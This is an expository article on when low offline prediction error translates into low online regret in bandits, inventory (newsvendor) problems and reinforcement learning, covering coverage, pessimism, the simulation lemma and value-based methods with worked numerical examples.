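# When offline predictive quality carries over to online regret guarantees in sequential decision-making

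## What does it mean for offline predictive quality to carry over to online performance?

Sequential decision-making is the problem of choosing actions one after another as their results come in. For example, a doctor picks treatments for a stream of patients, a news site picks an article for each visitor, and a shop decides how much stock to order each morning. Organisations that face such problems usually have a record of past choices and their outcomes, and a natural first step is to train a model on that record to predict outcomes. They can easily check the model by holding back part of the record during training and measuring the model's prediction error on that part. However, a low error there is not enough to guarantee good decisions, because once the model chooses the actions, its choices affect both what happens and which outcomes anyone sees.

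Research on when the promise does hold comes from bandit theory, reinforcement learning and operations research, which share most of their basic vocabulary.

### Decision problems and logs

The simplest formal version is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K actions and receives a reward drawn from that action's fixed probability distribution. The learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, single out this partial feedback as the feature that makes the problem interactive. For example, a doctor who prescribes one drug learns how the patient responded to it, but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

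In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information before each choice, such as the patient's medical history. The best action can depend on this information, so the learner needs a policy, which is a rule that maps the information to an action or to probabilities over actions.

In a contextual bandit, a doctor's treatment of one patient does not affect which patient comes next, but in a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner's actions can affect the states it sees later. The learner acts for H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step it takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP with one step is a multi-armed bandit if it has one state, and a contextual bandit with randomly drawn contexts if it has many.

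Logged data are past records of situations, the actions taken and the outcomes seen, all from before the new policy acts. The rule that chose those actions is the behaviour policy. It may be a manager's habit, an older piece of software or a randomised trial, and the analyst may not know what it was. Offline learning works from such a log alone. In online learning, the learner's own choices produce the data from which it learns next. (Theorists also use "online learning" for a different problem, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, whatever it predicted. Bandit learners have no such luxury.)

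### Measuring prediction

The usual score for a model that outputs a single number is the squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the log loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20 in natural logarithms. A forecast of 90% would have scored about 0.11.

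Even a perfect model has a positive log loss when outcomes are random. On tosses of a fair coin it scores log 2, about 0.693 per toss, and nobody can do better on average. Excess log loss subtracts this unavoidable part: it is the model's log loss minus that of the true distribution. Write p for the true probabilities, q for the model's, and E for the average over outcomes Y that follow p. Then

E[−log q(Y)] − E[−log p(Y)] = E[log(p(Y)/q(Y))] = KL(p‖q).

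The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. A model that gives the fair coin a 60% chance of heads has a log loss of about 0.714, so its excess, and its KL divergence from the truth, is about 0.02. Similarly, Foster and Rakhlin show that the excess squared error equals the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the true average outcomes.

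Log losses also add up along a sequence. If a model predicts each outcome in a sequence from the ones before it, its total excess log loss is the KL divergence between the true distribution of whole sequences and the model's. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on this identity.

Held-out data can measure a model's loss and the difference in loss between two models, but the analyst does not know the true distribution and so must estimate or assume the excess loss relative to it. The loss is also averaged over the situations and actions in the test data, and in logged data the behaviour policy chose those actions.

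### Measuring decisions

Regret is the reward that a learner loses by not always taking the best action or following the best policy. Cumulative regret sums the loss over all T rounds:

regret = Σ (average reward of the best action − average reward of the action taken).

Per-period regret is cumulative regret divided by T. A learner that settles on an action worth 0.1 less than the best one loses 0.1 every round, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to T. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so per-period regret falls towards zero. Sublinear regret counts as learning because in the long run the learner does about as well per round as someone who knew the best action from the start. For example, regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, or 0.01 and then 0.001 per round. For the K-armed bandit, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT)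 on every instance.

Some guarantees hold for every task, where a task is one instance of the problem, such as one article with its own unknown appeal or one product with its own demand. A guarantee on Bayesian regret is weaker because it covers only the average regret over a stated distribution of tasks. Cai and colleagues interpret Bayesian regret as the long-run regret of a firm that runs the same policy on many tasks from that distribution. If one task in a thousand has a per-period regret of 0.5, it adds only 0.0005 to the average, so Bayesian regret can be low even when the policy does badly on a few tasks.

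### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each action with the current probability that it is the best one. In its usual form, the learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible tasks. In each round it draws one possible task from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best for that task, and updates its beliefs from the result. An action with a 20% chance of being best therefore has a 20% chance of being chosen in that round. Doubtful actions still get some trials until the evidence rules them out, so the method needs no separate rule for exploration.

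If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior matches the distribution that generates the tasks, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling in a K-armed bandit is at most √(KT log K) over T rounds. With ten actions, this bound is about 480 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.048 per round, and it falls to 0.0048 per round over a million rounds. The condition on the prior matters because in practice someone has to estimate the prior, or a model that takes its place, from past data.

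### The newsvendor

The newsvendor problem, a standard inventory model in operations research, combines prediction and decision and is simple enough to work by hand. A shop orders x units before it knows the day's demand D. The day's cost is h for each unsold unit if x exceeds D, or b for each unit of unmet demand if D exceeds x.

Suppose the shop considers adding one unit to an order of x. If demand is x or less, the extra unit goes unsold and costs h. If demand is higher, the extra unit saves b. Adding it lowers the expected cost as long as b times the chance of higher demand exceeds h times the chance of demand at or below x, which is true until the chance of demand at or below x reaches b/(b + h). The best order is therefore the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. Operations researchers call b/(b + h) the critical ratio, or critical fractile.

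The shop, however, sees only its sales, which equal demand or the order, whichever is smaller. Here is a week in which it ordered 8 units every day:

| Day | Demand | Order | Sales | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 15 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Thursday | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Friday | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Customers wanted 47 units and bought 35. Let h be 1 and b be 3, so the critical ratio is 0.75, and treat these five days as the whole distribution of demand. The right order is 12, since demand was at or below 12 on four of the five days but at or below 9 on only three. Ordering 12 every day would have cost 25 over the five days, against 41 for ordering 8. The same calculation on the sales column gives 8, which the shop was already ordering.

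Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, call this the sales-as-demand heuristic. They note that it mirrors common practice in retail forecasting systems and can bias estimates downwards for popular items. The underlying problem is censoring, where the action taken hides part of the outcome. A record of which days ended in a stockout shows which sales figures understate demand, but not by how much.

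The repeated version, with a new order every day, differs from an ordinary bandit in two ways. First, a bandit learner sees its own reward, but the shop does not see its full cost. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this cost includes lost sales, which the shop cannot observe. Second, after selling out, the shop can work out what a smaller order would have sold but not what a larger one would have. For example, a day with 12 units in stock shows what an order of 8 would have sold, but a day when 8 units sold out does not show what an order of 12 would have sold.

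### The question in exact form

Suppose that a model trained offline has an excess loss of at most ε on held-out data, and that some rule turns its predictions into actions for T rounds. How large can the regret be, as a function of ε and T, averaged over which tasks, and under which assumptions? The hoped-for answer has the form

regret of the deployed policy ≤ regret with a perfect model + a penalty that vanishes as ε goes to zero.

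A learner with a perfect model still has some regret, because the model can describe exactly how products differ in their appeal, but the learner must still find out which kind of product it has.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a version of Thompson sampling that uses a learned sequence model. The bound is on per-period regret, averaged over the same distribution of tasks that they use to define the prediction loss. Their loss is summed over a sequence of T outcomes, so an excess of 0.001 per outcome, which looks tiny on a validation report, adds up to 1 when T is 1,000.

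The data used to measure the loss matters just as much. For the repeated newsvendor, Mukherjee and colleagues also split regret into an ideal part and a penalty. The penalty depends on the model's errors on histories the deployed policy produces, and they need further assumptions to control those errors through the loss on the logged data. Much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic results comes from this step from logged data to the deployed policy's histories.

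### Three ways the inference can fail

A log can contain little data on the actions a new policy would choose. If the shop ordered 8 units on 360 days last year and 20 units on the other five, a model can be badly wrong about orders of 20 and still score well, because those days make up little more than 1% of the test. Enough additional days with orders of 20 would correct the model. Bounds for this case depend on coverage, meaning how often the log contains the situations the new policy will meet and the actions it will choose.

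More data of the same kind do not always help. If the shop had ordered 8 units every day for a century, its records would show precisely how often demand reaches 8, but not whether customers on sold-out days wanted 9 units or 90. A model could still forecast sales at that order level with no avoidable error. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) separates the loss due to a limited number of samples, which shrinks as the log grows, from the loss due to censoring, which does not depend on the number of samples. The second loss reflects a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of the kind logged could determine the quantity needed for the decision.

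A deployed policy can also stop collecting the data it needs to correct its mistakes, even when trying a different action would provide it. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, tries each once. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its only trial, and the policy never chooses it again. Its expected reward is then 1/4 below the best possible in every later round. If the learner saw the rewards of both actions every round, the same greedy rule would soon correct itself. Cai and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which mistaken beliefs lead to actions that fit those beliefs and rarely yield the data that would overturn them.

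In the newsvendor problem, these failures reinforce each other. A shop that orders 8, sells 8 and takes 8 to be the demand will order 8 again, so its log grows longer without becoming more informative. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that good offline prediction may for this reason fail to produce good decisions under conservative policies, which for a shop means small orders. Deliberately varying the order on even a few days can help considerably. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the worst-case regret of an order based on 50 past days of sales, using a standard statistical correction for censoring. Replacing one of the 50 censored days with a day on which the shop had stocked enough to meet any possible demand cut that regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

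## Why can a model that predicts the log well still pick bad actions?

Like the shop's five days with orders of 20, a rarely logged action hardly affects a held-out score, but a new policy may take it all the time. The damage is easiest to calculate for one-step decisions, meaning bandits with or without contexts. (When actions affect later situations, errors can also build up from step to step.)

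### From prediction error to regret

Write r(a) for the true average reward of action a in some situation, and f(a) for the model's prediction of it. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest prediction, which the greedy policy takes. The regret in that situation splits into three parts:

r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − f(a*)] + [f(a*) − f(â)] + [f(â) − r(â)].

The middle part is never positive because â has the highest prediction, so regret is at most the model's error on the best action plus its error on the chosen action.

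The concentrability coefficient, C, connects these two errors to the log. It is the largest ratio between how often a policy takes an action in a situation and how often the log contains that pair. If a policy always takes an action that makes up 1% of the log, C is 100. No pair counts more than C times as heavily under the policy as it does in the log, so the policy's mean squared error is at most C times the log's. The average absolute error is in turn at most the square root of the mean squared error. Applying both facts to the greedy policy and to the best policy gives

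regret per round ≤ 2 × √(C × mean squared error on the log),

where C is the larger of the two policies' coefficients. The mean squared error here is the excess loss, not the raw one.

Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 20%, and A makes up 99% of the logged actions and B 1%. A model correctly predicts 0.6 for A but predicts 0.7 for B. Its mean squared error against the true success rates, averaged over the log, is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. Measured against observed outcomes in held-out records, its squared error would be about 0.2417, compared with 0.2392 for a perfect model, a difference of about 1%. Yet the greedy policy takes B every time and loses an average of 0.4 successes per round compared with always taking A.

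This is consistent with the bound. With C at 100, the bound is 2 × √0.25 = 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with the same coverage, the mean squared error would have to be 0.000025, a hundred times smaller than it is here.

Organisations can also improve the log instead of the model. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in their survey of the theory, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, that operators of contextual bandits often choose a small share of actions uniformly at random for this reason. If a news site shows 5% of its visitors a random article out of ten, every article reaches at least 0.5% of visitors, so C is at most 200 for any policy. Without randomisation, C can be infinite. Reweighting the log to estimate the new policy's reward still takes about C times as many records, by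 Jiang and Xie's bound.

### The selection effect

Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes estimation errors more likely to matter. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Even if the estimate for each action is right on average, the estimate for the chosen action is too high on average.

Chance results in the log that raise an action's estimated value also make that action more likely to be chosen, so the chosen action's estimate tends to be too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* The best action does not depend on the log, so if the estimates are unbiased, the error in its estimate averages out to zero over possible logs.

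Suppose ten actions all have a true mean reward of 0, with reward noise of standard deviation 1. If the log holds 100 records of each, the highest of the ten estimates is on average about 0.15 too high. If one action has only one record and the others still have 100, the highest estimate is on average about 0.48 too high, and the action with one record has the highest estimate about 44% of the time.

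Nothing is lost there because all ten actions are equally good. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the effect does cause regret. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the log has 1,000 records, of which 980 are of the best action and one each is of twenty others. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the twenty gave a reward of 1 on its only trial. The greedy policy then takes such an action and loses 1/4 per round on average, although the model is exactly right on 98% of the log.

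A larger log does not always solve this problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every log size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the log in expectation, but the greedy choice loses almost 0.3 on average.

### Ranking actions by a lower bound

Pessimism ranks each action by a lower confidence bound on its value instead of by the estimate. In the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse for bandits, the learner counts the records of each action, averages their rewards and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the count grows. It then takes the action with the highest result. With K actions, N(a) records of action a and an allowed failure probability of δ, the penalty is

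b(a) = √( log(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ).

An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean.

Suppose the log in the example contains 990 records of A, averaging 0.6, and ten of B, averaging 0.7. Separate 95% Hoeffding intervals extend 0.04 either side of A's average and 0.43 either side of B's. The lower bounds are about 0.56 for A and 0.27 for B, so the pessimistic rule chooses A and loses nothing. The formula above, which splits the 5% allowance between the two actions, gives lower bounds of 0.55 and 0.23 and the same choice.

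The interval for B misses its true mean of 0.2. An action that succeeds 20% of the time has a probability below one in a thousand of succeeding at least seven times in ten tries. The rule still makes the right choice because the penalty is large enough to keep B below A. A log with a thousand such rarely tried actions would contain, on average, nearly one result this extreme, and a greedy policy would choose that action.

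The proof that pessimism works is short. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, which has probability at least 1 − δ. Let L(a) = f(a) − b(a) be the lower bound, and let â now be the action with the highest L. Then:

- r(â) ≥ L(â), because L is a valid lower bound;
- L(â) ≥ L(a*), because â has the highest lower bound;
- L(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*), because f(a*) is at most b(a*) below the truth.

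Regret is therefore at most 2b(a*), twice the penalty on the best action. This bound doesn't depend on the penalty on the chosen action. The same argument for the greedy policy gives a bound of b(a*) + b(â), and the second term can be huge if â is rare in the data.

Pessimism can do badly when the better action is rare in the log. If B's true mean and its average in the log are both 0.8 and everything else stays the same, B's lower bound is about 0.37. That is still below A's 0.56, so the pessimistic rule picks A again and loses 0.2 per round.

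| | B truly 0.2, estimate 0.7 | B truly 0.8, estimate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for A | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Lower bound for B | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Greedy choice and loss | B, 0.4 | B, 0 |
| Pessimistic choice and loss | A, 0 | A, 0.2 |

If the log grew while each action's share and average stayed the same, the rule would switch to B at about 3,700 records, about 37 of them for B. A fixed log never reaches that size, and whether a pessimistic policy would learn to choose B after deployment is a separate question.

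### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that the log contains the best policy's actions often enough. Greedy choice needs all-policy coverage, because an error could make any action look best. The concentrability coefficient of the best policy, C*, is one divided by the best action's share of the log in a bandit.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's expected regret after N records is at most of order √(C*/N), up to logarithmic factors. When C* is 2 or more, no method that knows only C* and the log can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from those factors. In the first version of the example, C* is 1.01 and their high-probability bound, with δ at 5%, is about 0.13. In the second version, C* is 100 and 1,000 records are too few for the bound to apply. The guarantee also holds when the rule is compared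 with any other action that the log covers, so in the second version the rule still does nearly as well as A or better.

Pessimism is not always the best way to use a log. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the records, and the regret from copying the most frequent action falls exponentially with N. But copying fails completely once C* exceeds 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single penalty setting makes their bandit algorithm optimal in both cases.

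The guarantee is better for contextual bandits with at least two situations. With S situations, the regret of the pessimistic rule is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, again up to logarithms, which matches the best possible rate for every C*. The second term accounts for situations where the best action never appears in the log. This result describes the rate, but the penalty in the proof is too large to be practical because it contains a factor of 2,000 under the square root. With two situations, two actions and δ at 5%, the penalty stays above 1, the whole range of rewards, until a situation-action pair has about 10,000 records.

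Jin and colleagues extend the argument to any problem where valid penalties can be constructed. For one-step decisions, their theorem bounds regret by twice the average penalty on the best policy's actions. They assume nothing about coverage, so poor coverage makes the bound larger but doesn't invalidate it. The behaviour policy does not have to be fixed either. They require only that the records come from the environment in which the new policy will act, and that each outcome depends on the past only through the current situation and action.

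The clearest comparison comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, who bound the regret of both rules when they use the same fitted model. Let γ bound the model's root mean squared error on the log. Then

- greedy regret ≤ 2γ√(C_all − 1),
- pessimistic regret ≤ 2γ√(C* − 1).

Their coefficients average over situations instead of taking the worst one. C_all is the average of 1/p, where p is the lowest logging probability among the actions that some model in the class would rank first in a given situation. In the first version of the example, γ is about 0.05, C_all is 100 and C* is 1.01, so the greedy bound is about 0.99 and the pessimistic bound about 0.01.

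To achieve this improvement, the pessimistic rule needs γ and the behaviour policy's probabilities. For simple averages of independent records, Hoeffding's inequality gives the penalties. For a fitted model, γ also includes the error that remains when no model in the class matches the truth. Lee and colleagues point out that a worst-case value for this error may be too crude to be useful.

### Errors that do not affect the choice

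Mean squared error can also overstate the risk that a model will pick bad actions. If a model overestimates every article by 0.1 on Mondays, it still ranks Monday's articles correctly. Lee and colleagues therefore define γ after subtracting the model's average error over the logged actions in each situation.

This suggests training on differences between scores. Lee and colleagues study logs that contain several scored actions for the same situation, such as several responses to one prompt. A pointwise loss fits each score, while a pairwise loss fits the difference between two scores in the same situation, so anything that shifts both equally cancels out. When the model class is finite, the pairwise loss removes from the error bound the penalty for failing to fit such shifts. For linear models, either loss can do better. The pairwise loss wastes data if the absolute scores are easy to fit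 and the log contains few informative pairs.

They also tested both losses on 1,000 prompts. A small language model (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) wrote the responses, and three existing reward models, which are trained to rate responses, scored them. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, pairwise training had lower regret than the other loss for all three reward models. With 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

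Concentrability also overstates the danger because it ignores what data on one action reveals about others. Suppose a drug's benefit is correctly modeled as proportional to its dose, and the log contains only doses of 1 mg. The model's error at 2 mg is exactly twice its error at 1 mg, so the squared error is only four times as large, but C is infinite because 2 mg never appears in the log.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, build a general measure on this idea. Let f* be the true reward function, which they assume belongs to the class of models. A policy π has transfer exponent ρ and transfer factor C if every model f in the class satisfies

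(average of f* − f under π)^(2ρ) ≤ C × (average of (f* − f)² on the log).

With ρ = 1, the smallest such factor is never larger than the concentrability coefficient, and in the dose example it is 4. Errors under π can also cancel, because the left side averages them before raising the average to a power. In the paper's extreme case, actions are points in space, and each has reward 1 or 0 depending on which side of an unknown plane through the origin it lies. Every policy under comparison picks a random point on a sphere centered at the origin. Two policies with different radii never choose the same point, but both have an expected reward of exactly 1/2, so switching between them loses no reward.

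An exponent ρ above 1 means the log has few records where the models disagree. Suppose the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold, and the share of records within a distance t above the threshold is proportional to t⁴. A model that puts the threshold t too high has a squared error of order t⁴ on the log, but its estimate of the value of a policy that picks actions uniformly is off by order t, so ρ is 2.

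Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that when ρ is at least 1 and the log is large enough, the best achievable regret is of order (C·d/n)^(1/(2ρ)), ignoring logarithmic factors and a dependence on the number of actions. Here n is the number of records and d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the model class is and is about the number of parameters for linear models. Halving the regret takes four times as many records when ρ = 1 and sixteen times as many when ρ = 2.

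The method that reaches this rate is another form of pessimism. It starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. In each pass, it considers the models that fit the log almost as well as the best-fitting one and selects the one under which the current policy earns the least reward. It then shifts the policy towards the actions that this model rates highly. The method can be run without knowing ρ or C. Nguyen-Tang and Arora caution that their results do not show these coefficients to be necessary for learning, so some problems that look unlearnable by this measure may still be learnable.

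### When a large gap makes error harmless

All of these regret bounds grow smoothly with error, but when there are only a few actions, the greedy choice changes only when the errors are large enough to reverse the ranking. If the errors on the best action and a rival add up to less than the gap between their true means, the greedy policy will not choose the rival. In the example, the gap is 0.4 and the error on B is 0.5. If the model had predicted 0.55 for B, the error would still have been large, at 0.35, but the greedy policy would have chosen A and had no regret.

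When estimates are averages of records and two actions differ a lot, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order falls quickly as records are added. If B's true success rate is 20%, the chance that its average reaches 60% is about 0.6% with ten records and about 0.01% with twenty.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a result of this kind for language models trained on human preferences. People compare responses from a reference model, and the learner fits a reward model to their choices. The expected reward lost by taking the fitted model's top-ranked response instead of the truly best one falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε is therefore proportional to log(1/ε).

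The assumptions are strong. The true reward must belong to the class of candidate reward models, and under every candidate, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin in essentially every context. The margin requirement excludes prompts with two almost equally good answers, although choosing the worse one loses little reward.

Kang's result still depends on coverage. It defines the best response as the best one the reference model can produce. The proof requires that any candidate whose top choice is substantially worse than that response fit the logged comparisons worse than the truth, on average, by at least some fixed amount. Kang proves that this amount is positive but doesn't give its size. If the reference model produces the best response to a prompt once in a million attempts, a candidate that misjudges only that response fits the log almost perfectly, and the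 exponential decline becomes very slow.

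## What changes when each action affects later states?

In every calculation so far, a bad choice reduced the reward only in that round. But if a shop's unsold stock carries over, today's order also changes tomorrow's stock, so a wrong forecast for Monday distorts the plan for the rest of the week. The problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP). Each step's reward here is between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps is at most H.

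One way to plan is to fit a model of the next-state probabilities and then calculate each policy's expected total reward under the model. The simulation lemma bounds the error in that calculation.

### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures one-step error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, forecasts of 30% and 31% for rain are 0.01 apart. If a quantity lies between 0 and B, its averages under two distributions differ by at most B times the total variation distance between them.

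Fix a policy, and assume that the rewards are known. Now imagine a series of mixed runs, in which run number h follows the real dynamics for the first h steps and the model afterwards. Run 0 takes place entirely in the model, and run H entirely in reality. Runs h − 1 and h reach step h in the same way and differ only in whether the model or reality produces the next state. After that, both follow the model, with at most H − h of reward still to come. Their values therefore differ by at most (H − h) × ε_h, where ε_h is the model's average one-step error on the states and actions that the policy really reaches at step h. If every ε_h is at most ε, adding up the differences gives

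|value in the model − real value| ≤ ε × H(H − 1)/2.

Theorists often quote the looser form H²ε, which also covers errors of size ε in the rewards. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, H²ε allows an error of 10 out of a possible 100, and the sharper sum allows about 5.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, has a 0.001 probability of breaking down after each step, and earns nothing once broken. A model that leaves out breakdowns predicts total earnings of 100 over 100 steps, but the true average is about 95.2, so the error is almost 5.

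*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002) and says the error grows quadratically with the horizon. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the growth is linear, which it calls the best possible rate in general. The two descriptions agree because the first measures error in total reward and the second measures it as a fraction of the largest possible total reward, H, which turns H²ε into Hε.

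The usual bound is useless at long horizons. For the same machine over 1,000 steps, H²ε is 1,000, the whole range of possible rewards, while the true error is about 368. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attributes the problem to how the standard proof handles compounding probability errors. If the one-step error is at most ε in every state, one can pair each real run with a model run so that the chance they have separated after h steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^h. For the machine, summing this chance over the steps gives exactly the true error. Lobel's bound, which is for discounted rewards, is tight including its constants and grows sublinearly in ε.

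### Which one-step error to measure

These bounds do not apply to every kind of one-step error. A model of a robot arm that always predicts a position one millimetre off would have a tiny squared error, but its total variation distance from the truth could be 1 because it never predicts the exact position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for errors measured by distance. If the dynamics can stretch the gap between two states by a factor L > 1 at each step, a one-step error of ε can grow to roughly ε × L^H/(L − 1) after H steps. With L = 1.1 and H = 100, that is about 138,000 times the one-step error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* argues that the bad reputation of learned dynamics comes from training on distance-based losses such as squared error, not from error accumulation itself.

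Log loss does control total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(KL/2), so an average excess log loss of 0.000002 per step guarantees an average distance of at most 0.001. Log loss also gives a better dependence on the horizon. Foster and Rakhlin prove a version of the lemma that compares the distributions of whole runs, and excess log losses add up along a run. If the excess is δ per step on the states the policy visits, then

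|value in the model − real value| ≤ H × √(Hδ/2).

With H = 100 and δ = 0.000002, the error is at most 1 out of 100, instead of 5 or 10. A model that assigns zero probability to breakdowns has infinite log loss, so the machine is not a counterexample.

### Coverage over a whole run

Both δ and ε refer to states that the new policy visits, but an analyst can only measure them on the log. As in the one-step case, the average total variation error under the policy is at most C times the average on the log, where C is the concentrability coefficient, so the bound becomes H²Cε. With C = 10 in the example, it is 100, which rules nothing out. The log-loss bound, H × √(HCδ/2), grows more slowly with C because C is under the square root. It is about 3.2 with C = 10 and 10 with C = 100.

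C is often much larger here than in a bandit, because it depends on all the earlier actions that lead to a state. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct presses in a row, each on one of two buttons, and a wrong press ends the attempt. If the log comes from random pressing, half of the presses recorded at each step are correct. But only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, so C for the policy that always opens it is about a million. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) points out that C can also be modest for the good policies and exponentially large for some others, which a guarantee covering every policy must still include.

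*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives another version of the lemma without C. It uses the model's error on the log and adds a term for how much the new policy's choices differ from the behaviour policy's. That term also grows with the square of the horizon, so the result is useful only for policies close to the one that produced the log.

### Learning values instead of dynamics

Predicting the whole next state may be harder than choosing a good action requires. Value-based methods instead predict one number, Q*(s, a), which is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A learner that knew Q* could take the action with the highest value.

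In a bandit, each logged reward is a noisy measurement of Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In a problem with several steps, no record contains such a measurement, because the logged reward covers only one step and the behaviour policy may have acted badly afterwards. Learners therefore use the Bellman equation, in which Q*(s, a) equals the average of the immediate reward plus the highest Q* in the next state. They build each training label by adding the logged reward to their own prediction of the highest Q* in the logged next state.

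Choosing the function that best predicts its own labels can fail even with unlimited data, as Chen and Jiang (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Besides the true error, the squared loss includes the variance of the label over random next states, which penalises functions that correctly distinguish good next states from bad ones. For example, if a first step leads with equal chance to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, the true values of the three states are 0.5, 1 and 0. These values fit the second step perfectly, but the first step's labels are 1 or 0 and its prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. With values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, each step has a squared error of 0.0625 and the total is 0.125, so minimising the loss selects the wrong function.

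Fitted Q-iteration avoids this by working in rounds. Each round holds the previous function fixed, uses it to compute labels, and fits a new function to them by ordinary regression. The model class must therefore contain the correct answer to each round's regression, whichever function produced the labels. This condition is called Bellman completeness, and it means that applying one Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Realizability, the usual requirement in supervised learning, requires only that the class contain Q*.

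Under completeness and coverage of all policies, Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration loses at most a fraction ε of the maximum value with a number of records of order

C × log(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and δ is now the allowed failure probability. They discount a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of H, and doubling this effective horizon takes 16 times as many records.

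Adding functions to a class can break completeness. It never removes Q* from the class, but a new function's Bellman update may fall outside it. A larger neural network can therefore satisfy completeness less well than a smaller one. Chen and Jiang proved that realizability and coverage are enough for models of the dynamics, and conjectured that they are not enough for value functions.

### When linear values are not enough

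Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features and that the log covers all feature directions as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, ordinary least squares would work well for a one-step problem. But over H steps, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant.

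With d = 8 and H = 20, their hard instance has two actions and 100 states, with four ordinary states and one special state at each step. From any ordinary state, one action leads to the special state at the next step, and the other leads to an ordinary state at the next step. Special states lead only to special states. The log contains every ordinary state and both actions equally often, but no special state.

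The features make the value of a special state exactly twice the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state at the same step. That action leads to the next special state, so the value of the special state doubles with each step back from the end. At the last step, each ordinary state gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 doublings, the value of the first special state, where every run starts, is either 0 or 1. All other logged rewards are 0, so the learner has to distinguish an average of 0 from an average of 2⁻²⁰ using only these last-step rewards, which takes on the order of 4²⁰, or a trillion, records. A single online run would distinguish the two cases, because the first special state immediately gives a reward of either 0 or 0.5.

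Exact linearity thus lets the learner extrapolate to states the log lacks, but extrapolating multiplies the estimation error at each step. Wang and colleagues show that least-squares policy evaluation, the standard method, is unbiased here but has a variance that grows exponentially with the horizon. The same obstacle applies to choosing a policy. If the learner must first choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the instance, it has to know the instance's value to choose well.

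### When full coverage is not enough

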